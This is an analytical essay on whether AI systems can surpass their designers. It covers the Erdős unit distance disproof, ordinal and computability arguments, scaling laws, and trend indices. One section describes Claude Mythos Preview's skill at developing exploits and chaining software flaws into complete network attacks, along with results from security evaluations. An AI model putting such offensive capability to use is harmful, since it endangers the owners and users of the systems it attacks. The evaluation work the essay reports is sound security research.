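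In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements of points contain at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. In the square grids that mathematicians had thought essentially the best, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows.

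Nobody could have put the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture into the model, because nobody had found it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon says that most people believed Erdős was right, and that probably everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Daniel Litt, called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

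*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later attempt at the same problem with a different company's model. Its researchers used a system of many AI agents that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This is weaker evidence of originality than the first result because the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. But it suggests that both models had learned the mathematics needed for the solution. In that sense people had put something in, but Turing's answer applies here. Human mathematicians also work with what they have been taught, and for 80 years they had not combined it in this way.

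A second result from 2026 counts against the idea that machines find such things by trying everything, which would be another way of following orders. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps, made of polynomial formulas, that send each point of a space to another point. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point in a certain uniform way, then other polynomial formulas can reverse the whole map. In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

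In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Turing had expected learning machines to make some mistakes. Developers who give a model thousands of problems in this way can't be supplying the method for each solution.

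The table shows how much less people have had to supply.

| Machine | What people supplied | What the machine worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers | The formula and every operation | The numbers |
| Samuel's checkers program | The rules, the features, the learning procedure and the aim | The weights and the moves |
| OpenAI's model on the unit distance problem | The training and the problem | The arrangement of points and the proof |

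Lovelace was right that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do, but that limit no longer holds for machines in general. People now use machines to get results by methods they did not know how to specify.

These results also show that Wiener's concern about time matters when a system is already acting on its conclusions. Mathematicians checked and simplified the unit distance proof after the model had finished, and the delay did no harm because an unchecked proof does nothing on its own. People will take far longer to understand the 722 manuscripts than OpenAI took to post them, but that delay is harmless for the same reason.

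The mathematical results don't show whether the models had purposes that nobody chose. People chose the problems, so the purpose of the work came from people, as Samuel said it always would. The models used means that nobody foresaw, but a proof would probably look the same whether or not the system that wrote it had other aims.

Samuel's account is less reassuring on this point than he thought. He allowed that a machine may derive subsidiary intentions by rules the programmer specified. But in a footnote he described how the program could have followed his rules perfectly and learned to count squares. So a machine's purpose can come entirely from what people put into it even if none of them wanted that purpose.

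## Attempted proofs that designers cannot build something superior

Lovelace's objection relies on the intuition that a maker must be superior to what it makes, and several later authors have tried to prove something like it. A successful proof would refute premise 3 of the single-system argument, that one build can reach superintelligence, because a superintelligence surpasses its designers. A machine could still exceed a modest aim while remaining less able than its designers.

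### Ranking machines by infinite numbers

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) ranks machines by ordinals, which are numbers that extend counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after every whole number. ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow it, ω · 2 comes after all of those, and the series never ends.

A computer program can stand for an ordinal, defined as the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

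| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 |
| B | Program A | 1 |
| C | Program B | 2 |
| D | A, B, C and so on, forever | ω |
| E | Program D | ω + 1 |

Getting from 1 to 2 takes only repetition, but getting to ω takes the idea of a program that prints the whole pattern. Alexander conjectures that each such leap requires more intelligence than the ones before it, so he measures a machine's intelligence by the ordinals it can name.

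His proof relies on the fact that nobody can count down through the ordinals forever. The first step down from ω must land on a whole number, such as a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

The machines in the proof are idealized. Each one sits in an empty room for eternity and lists everything it knows. It knows every logical truth, it draws the consequences of what it knows, and it is never wrong. Its level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program. A machine that knew programs for all the whole numbers and for no larger ordinals would be at level ω.

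One machine "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and also knows that everything the other knows is true. Alexander proves that the endorsing machine is always at a higher level. Suppose a designer totally endorses its product:

1. The designer knows the product's code, so it can write a new program that prints every program the product knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. The designer knows that the product is truthful, so it knows that everything the new program prints really does stand for an ordinal.
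3. By the rule above, the new program also stands for an ordinal, the smallest one greater than all of the product's. The designer knows the rule, so it knows this too.
4. That ordinal is the product's level. The designer knows a program for it, so the designer's own level must be higher.

For example, if the product is at level ω, the designer's new program stands for ω, and the designer is at level ω + 1 or above.

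Alexander thinks this applies to real design. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code, and if it wants the new machine to be intelligent, it will make sure that machine does not believe mathematical falsehoods. So the new machine will rank below its designer. For readers who reject ordinals as a measure of intelligence, he also shows that there can be no infinite chain of machines in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would have to go down forever. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, though he does not entirely rule one out.

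### What the designer has to know

The result about chains is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because it allows chains of any finite length, even a million machines. The case against a superior product therefore rests on the theorem about levels. That theorem's weakest premise is that designers can vouch for what they build.

The theorem limits what designers can know about their products, not what they can produce. For example, a program can easily make an exact copy of itself, which is at the same level as the original. By the theorem, the original cannot totally endorse the copy. Since it knows the copy's code, it must be unable to know that the copy is always right. The machine could also add to the copy a guess that a certain program stands for an ordinal beyond any the machine knows. If the guess is correct, it counts as knowledge on Alexander's definition, and the copy outranks its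 maker.

Trained systems are in a similar position to the copy with a guess in it. An AI company has a model's code, since it holds every number in the network and the program that runs it. But it cannot vouch for everything the model asserts, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts over a sign error. Alexander's machines are never wrong, so a system that makes such mistakes is not one of them. The theorem therefore does not cover a system whose makers cannot vouch for what it knows, and premise 1 of the single-system argument describes such makers. However, a system its makers cannot vouch for may just be a bad one.

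Developers could build a machine they can vouch for by letting it assert only what a trusted proof checker accepts. If the developers themselves count as idealized machines, Alexander's theorem then ranks them above their product. They rank higher only because Alexander compares what each would know after thinking forever. The product might still prove more in an afternoon than the developers could in their lifetimes. A singularity would depend on what a system can do in months or years, which ordinals measure poorly.

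A product might also learn things after its designer has finished. Alexander replies that the product has made only finitely many observations at any moment, and somebody could tell the designer what they were. But a designer who isn't told can fall behind, since the reply shows only that a fully informed designer would stay ahead.

He allows one exception. If two designers each write part of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, so the machine may outrank them both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, which says that there cannot be an infinite chain of organisms in which each produces the next asexually. The secrecy is essential because two designers who shared their code would amount to one designer who knew all of it. An AI company that shares its code internally would therefore not qualify. But it does not need the exception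 if it cannot vouch for the finished model.

Measuring intelligence with ordinals creates a subtler problem for the recursive route. If intelligence is an ordinary number, improvements of a fixed size eventually pass any level. Chalmers relies on this when he argues that steps of at least δ lead to superintelligence. With ordinals, however, machines can improve through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever without reaching ω, the first infinite ordinal. Alexander imagines a master machine that spends eternity designing better and better machines while keeping them all below its own level. This problem does not arise for abilities that ordinary numbers can measure, such as the amount of research a system completes in a year.

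### Machines of a higher class

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, calls the singularity a "mathematical impossibility" in the Mind Matters News interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022).

His argument depends on the classes into which computer scientists sort machines, according to the problems they could solve with unlimited time. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers belong to the class of the Turing machine, an imaginary device that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A machine that could solve it would belong to a higher class. Bringsjord reasons as follows:

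1. In an intelligence explosion, each machine has to create one that is more powerful in kind.
2. A machine in one class cannot create a machine in a higher class.
3. So the later machines can only be faster than the earlier ones.
4. Greater speed is not greater intelligence.

The justification for the second step is that if a Turing machine could build and use a device that solved the halting problem, it could pass every question to the device and report the answers. It would then have solved the halting problem itself, which no Turing machine can do. To support the fourth step, Bringsjord points out that nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly, or thinks Picasso was a better painter than Rembrandt because he may have finished sooner.

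Chalmers answered an earlier version of this argument in 2012. His main reply is that a machine's class does not determine its intelligence. If people are in the Turing machine's class, so are mice, apes and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class, so it may have plenty of room for superintelligence. Chalmers also notes that the second step holds only for a machine that works with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI might find them and direct the building of a device that uses them.

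The main reply defeats the argument. Samuel's checkers program and the best AI systems of 2026 are in the same class, so a difference in class cannot explain why one is weak and the others are strong. Nobody has shown that superintelligence requires solving the halting problem.

The third step also leaves out improvement through better methods. Two chess programs can run on the same computer at the same speed, and one can still beat the other every time. Bringsjord makes a similar point earlier in the interview, when he accuses people who base forecasts on computing power of a "hardware fetish". He says finding the right process to run is much harder than running it faster. But a designer that found better processes could improve its successors without moving them to a higher class or speeding them up.

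Bringsjord also argues that people are in a higher class than any computer, so AI can never reach the human level. This argument matters more for the single-system route, because it does not depend on machines creating machines. His evidence is that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, whereas an algorithm must be finite. However, a proof about an infinite set is a finite text, and a computer can check it or even find it. In an interview with Mind Matters News, he challenged believers in AI to produce an algorithm that could make meaningful contributions to mathematics, and said this had never happened. Algorithms made such contributions repeatedly in 2026, including the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

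He also gave a test that he thought a machine had no chance of passing. Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, and the machine must say how many more would bring the total to the seventh prime number, and explain why. (The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine.) Language models now answer such questions easily. Their success removes the examples that were supposed to show that human minds fall outside the Turing machine's class, though it does not prove that they belong to it. Chalmers argues that if people do belong to a higher class, their brains must use some natural process that ordinary computers lack, and engineers might be able to use it too.

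### Whether intelligence requires a model of the brain

The broadest claim comes from an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. The book first appeared in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Its main argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least equals human intelligence or copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world:

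- **A1.** An AGI requires technology at least about as intelligent as people.
- **A2.** The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- **B1.** An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the original behaves.
- **B2.** Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- **B4.** So nobody can emulate them in software.
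- **C.** So an AGI is impossible.

A second argument extends this conclusion to the singularity:

- **D1.** A singularity requires an AI that can build a machine more intelligent than itself.
- **D2.** At least at first, that AI would need people's help with a series of very complex goals, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively.
- **D3.** Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- **D4.** So a singularity requires an AGI.
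- **E.** So a singularity is impossible.

D1 describes only the recursive route, so E does not apply to the single-system route. C does apply to that route, because a superintelligence would also be an AGI. If C is true, premise 3 of the single-system argument is false.

D2 looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith assume that an AI would have to persuade people to help it improve AI. In 2026 the leading companies don't need persuading, because they already assign AI research to their models.

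Landgrebe and Smith call a system "complex" if it keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. Equations can capture the behavior of such a system only partially, whereas explicit equations can capture how a "logic system" behaves, however many parts it has. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say they mean "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, in which it is impossible to write a program that solves the halting problem.

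### Is emulating the brain the only way?

As stated, A2 conflicts with how people build AI. Nobody made a predictive model of the brain before training today's language models. Chalmers pointed out in 2012 that machine learning might reach intelligence by a route very different from the human one. Layzell's evolved oscillators are a simpler example, because he got working circuits without first modeling them.

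Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes this objection by separating simulation from emulation. A program simulates a person's ability if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also works in the same way. For example, two programs can both sort a list correctly while moving the items in a different order. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only simulation. He compares the book's argument to saying that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when they could go by rocket.

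Landgrebe and Smith do consider other strategies, and they reply that a trained neural network is itself a mathematical model, even though an automatic procedure produced it. If no mathematical model can capture intelligent behaviour, training will not produce one that does. This argument is better than the original but different, because it no longer needs A2 and depends entirely on whether a trained model of behaviour can be good enough.

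Rapaport doubts that anyone has proved that designers cannot build a superior AI. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith's book asserts that no mathematical method could ever model complex systems, but mostly gives evidence that no known method does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a new method would require discoveries greater than Newton and Leibniz's calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought no such method would ever be found. But Rapaport remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus. The opinion of two physicists is also not a proof. Rapaport also found that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems calls these systems "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they are beyond understanding.

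A proof that designers cannot build something superior would resemble the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his half of a planned debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport observes that no such argument about human thought is generally accepted.

Rapaport also objects that the book asks for too much. Landgrebe and Smith want models accurate enough to predict a complex system, but people manage without such models of the world or of one another. A driver does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than people do. The book gives the example of a machine that fails to understand a pun. Rapaport replies that people miss puns too, and that a machine that missed them "might still 'rule the world'".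 Even if C is true, therefore, it does not establish the claim in the book's title, because a technology can gain great influence over people without matching them at everything.

### The argument from changing conditions

Landgrebe and Smith restated their case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, basing it on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases together. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances.

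Suppose many people start with £100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have £225, half have £90 and a quarter have £36. The average is £110.25, a gain of 5% a round, yet three-quarters of the players have lost money. Over a long game, a typical player loses about 5% a round and ends up with almost nothing, while the average keeps growing. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

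Training also relies on the model's average error on past examples. Theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that break this condition, so past examples can never be an adequate sample of what an intelligent system will have to face.

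Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails, but a model without a guarantee may still work. The gamble shows that non-ergodic processes are not always hard to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They accept this but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument then has to depend mainly on the complexity of those systems, and the lack of ergodicity adds less than it appeared to.

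People also learn from a limited past and face a changing world, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation. As materialists, they think the brain does this by physical means. Changing conditions therefore do not prevent every physical system from being intelligent, and they still have to show what prevents a computer from being intelligent.

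One argument that nothing prevents designers from building something superior uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer (a quantum one, in the physicist David Deutsch's version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem; that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure; and that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the open environment around it.

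The first two answers are good. The third shows how far B1 overstates what AGI needs, because an exact simulation of a person's brain, suitably connected to the world, would be as intelligent as that person whether or not it could predict the world. In the second, the authors concede more than they seem to notice. They do not think a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known, only that people cannot obtain the model, and they call this an "in-practice" limit. Such a limit may be very hard to overcome, but overcoming it would not be a contradiction, as solving the halting problem would be. Rapaport had made essentially the same criticism three years earlier.

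Landgrebe and Smith handle another common reply more successfully. According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Some people infer that a network could reproduce intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas what counts as intelligent behaviour may change with circumstances.

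### How the claim fares against the evidence

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores do not show general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built to avoid this problem, when it was released, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

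Memorised solutions make scores too high, but OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These included tests that rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. Because the audit shows that the benchmark was unreliable in both directions, it supports the sceptics less than they suggest.

They accept that a bad test proves nothing about what is possible, and that models still make measurable progress on tests that are harder to contaminate. But they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which no training material contained, is strong evidence against this prediction.

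Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules. When discussing DeepMind's success at Go, they had already said that the method works only in confined settings where rules determine everything. This answer would fairly defend their wider thesis, but not the prediction about new sequences.

Conversation is a better test of the thesis, since Landgrebe and Smith regard it as a prime example of a complex system. According to Rapaport, they wrote in the book that people could not even begin to collect the data to train a network that would respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. By July 2023 he thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its responses matter more than its understanding for an argument about what machines can do. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models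 as partial models of a complex system, good for producing mostly correct syntax. That is a very modest description, since these systems also hold conversations and write working software.

Their argument about software is stronger. They say that AI-written code has high error rates and often ignores how the rest of a system fits together, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. They concede that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully. Google DeepMind's finding that people still had to edit most code changes is consistent with this. This evidence shows that the systems were unreliable without supervision in 2026, but doesn't establish that they always will be.

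The second edition of the book adds an argument about practical intelligence, the skill people use without being conscious of it. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no training data could capture it. If they are right, an AI produced by a single build might far surpass people in mathematics and programming and still be clumsy at practical work, so it would fall short of superintelligence. But training data can include more than text. A robot can record its own movements and their results, and Samuel's program had already improved by learning from its own games. To prove their claim, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing a machine could observe or try for itself contains information about practical skill.

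## How far the abilities of AI systems have exceeded what their makers aimed at

Premise 2 of the single-system argument is that a system's abilities can exceed what its developers aimed at, and premise 3 is that the excess can be large enough, in one build, to reach superintelligence. The models of 2026 find methods that nobody gave them, but this doesn't establish premise 2, because a system can do that and still be only as capable as its developers hoped. No company publishes how far its models exceed what it aimed at. The available evidence is about how well developers can predict abilities, how far some models have exceeded the trend, and, in a few cases, what a company says it was training for.

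### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, because those scores show no sign of it. They asked whether even larger models would have more of these abilities.

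BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from the same year, gave researchers two ways to describe the pattern, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Linearity is how steadily scores rise as models grow, and breakthroughness is the extent to which models succeed only above a certain size.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that harsh scoring can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20.

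| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who recorded only the right-hand column would see almost no change for a while and then a jump from 12% to 36%, even though accuracy on each step had been rising steadily.

The arithmetic is correct, and it helps forecasters who know which steps to measure, but it removes less of the surprise than it seems to. Somebody who wants to break into a computer network gains little from getting 19 steps out of 20 right, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Nobody measures a small model's accuracy on the steps of a task that nobody has thought of, so an ability can improve smoothly for years and still surprise its developers.

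### What developers can predict before training

Developers are good at predicting a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training text. Researchers find the constants by training small models. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow, so the loss falls towards e, which scaling cannot remove. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

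The formula doesn't cover any ability. Predicting performance on particular tasks from loss has proved harder, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* calls doing so reliably a continuing challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. In controlled experiments, accuracy on a task often follows a simple curve as computing power increases, but noisy scores, emergent abilities and differences in how companies train their models often break the curve in realistic settings. Training after the first stage also draws out hidden abilities, so two models that used similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently.

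In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports them as log-perplexity, another name for the same kind of measure, and lists the abilities that appeared as it fell.

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
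| Below 0.8 | Major abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | Unknown |

OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which looks only slightly better than 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

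Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He does not know what the next ones will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's blunter comment that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale. Yudkowsky can't know that, since companies keep most of their forecasts private, but Pachocki was well placed to contradict him and had already said nearly the same thing. Pachocki's admission strongly supports premise 2, because developers who don't know which abilities a training run will produce can hardly keep those abilities within their aims.

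The unknown row of the table may be filled in soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. However, OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

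Loss also leaves out the later rounds of training, in which a model practises tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he grants that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this omission matters. The last column is Anthropic's own index of general ability.

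| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 was 12 points ahead of GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to the later training.

OpenAI did the later training to improve reasoning, so that gap isn't a case of a model exceeding what its makers aimed at. But according to Pachocki's history, OpenAI decided to train for step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 had turned out to be good at it. An ability that surprises developers in one model can become a target for the next, and even a large improvement in it may then be what they intended.

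### Claude Mythos Preview

The best documented candidate for an AI ability that exceeded its makers' aims is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, which it showed in April 2026 without being directly trained for it. Anthropic's security researchers called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and noted that the improvements that help a model fix software flaws also help it exploit them.

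In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to develop exploits "a step-change over previous frontier models" and give it as a main reason for the restricted release. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. They were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This resembles the 20-step task. If every block has to work, a moderate improvement on each could produce a large jump in finished attacks.

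By Duff's test, the skill probably counts as overshoot, because a model that wrote excellent software but hacked no better than the last one would presumably have pleased the company and caused it much less trouble. The case isn't entirely clear, since finding and fixing bugs is part of programming and the training may have come close to security work without anyone calling it that.

Mythos Preview's hacking abilities also followed a visible trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked these abilities in AI models since 2023, and in the two years before the release it saw the best models go from barely completing beginners' tasks to completing much harder ones. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. In the terms used for Tyrrel and the king, Anthropic permitted the result, since it must have known that a model better at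 programming might also be better at hacking, though it may not have foreseen how much better.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index and drew a straight line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

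Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through its development, that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Tests during training could therefore miss an overshoot, since a test of the early version would have found a good model but not an exceptional one.

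The practical gain is much less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws 21 notable organisations recorded publicly was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

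But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million worth of free use, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE says that even some small models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The best test is probably curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this part of the work is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

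The leap was therefore large in writing exploits, but it is uncertain whether there was one in finding the flaws to exploit, which a successful attack also requires.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so it gives a better idea of the extent of progress than results from one field do. Researchers can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

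Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. The trend line had reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or five months, ahead of it. The score was at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next record-setting model, which ran from about 164 to 174. None of the 13 record-setting models that Epoch AI used to draw the line had been more than two points above it.

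It is harder to say what the points mean in practice. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an increase of five points on Anthropic's version of the index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. A chance above 50% can't double, so it is better to think of the odds as doubling.

Mythos Preview's lead looks similar on Anthropic's index. The company fitted a line to its own best models, which had improved by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only one point above the same line. On the public index, Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend. Even if Mythos Preview had scored as high in April, it would have been only about two and a half months ahead. So the seven-month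 lead in writing exploits did not extend to all of the model's abilities.

Soon after Mythos Preview launched, Forecasting AI Futures asked in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic at first described it as a one-time jump. At the time, Anthropic could not say precisely how much steeper its trend had become, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where one puts the bend, and reports that Anthropic credited human research for the increase.

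By November the company had changed its view. Its report on the 5.2 models, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that a change of slope now fits the scores better than a one-time jump.

This revision weakens the case for premise 3. The single-system route requires one model that jumps far beyond its predecessors, and for a few months Mythos Preview looked like a small example. With later models on the chart, it looks more like an early point on a steeper line where each model is a moderate advance on the last, which fits the recursive route better.

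### Ahead of the trend, or beyond the aim

A trend line summarises what many companies' past models could do, not what the makers of one particular model intended. If the trend predicts a score of 170 for a certain month, the makers of a model released that month may have been aiming well above or well below 170.

| What the laboratory wanted | Aim | Result | Lead over the trend | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
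| A record, for which it paid ten times the usual cost | 176 | 176 | 6 | 0 |
| An ordinary next model | 170 | 176 | 6 | 6 |
| A cheap model for simple office work | 160 | 170 | 0 | 10 |

The laboratory with the largest overshoot is the one that no trend chart would pick out.

Some real leads look like the top row, including Gemini 4 Argon's, which Google DeepMind attributed to higher spending. Much of Mythos Preview's general lead may fit that row too. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he thinks the renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break. Because making a model larger is a deliberate choice, Anthropic must have wanted some of the extra ability that size brings, even if it did not want so much of that ability to be useful for hacking.

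Companies' own descriptions don't always make clear what they were aiming for. Fable 5.2 is unexpectedly good at controlling robots. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

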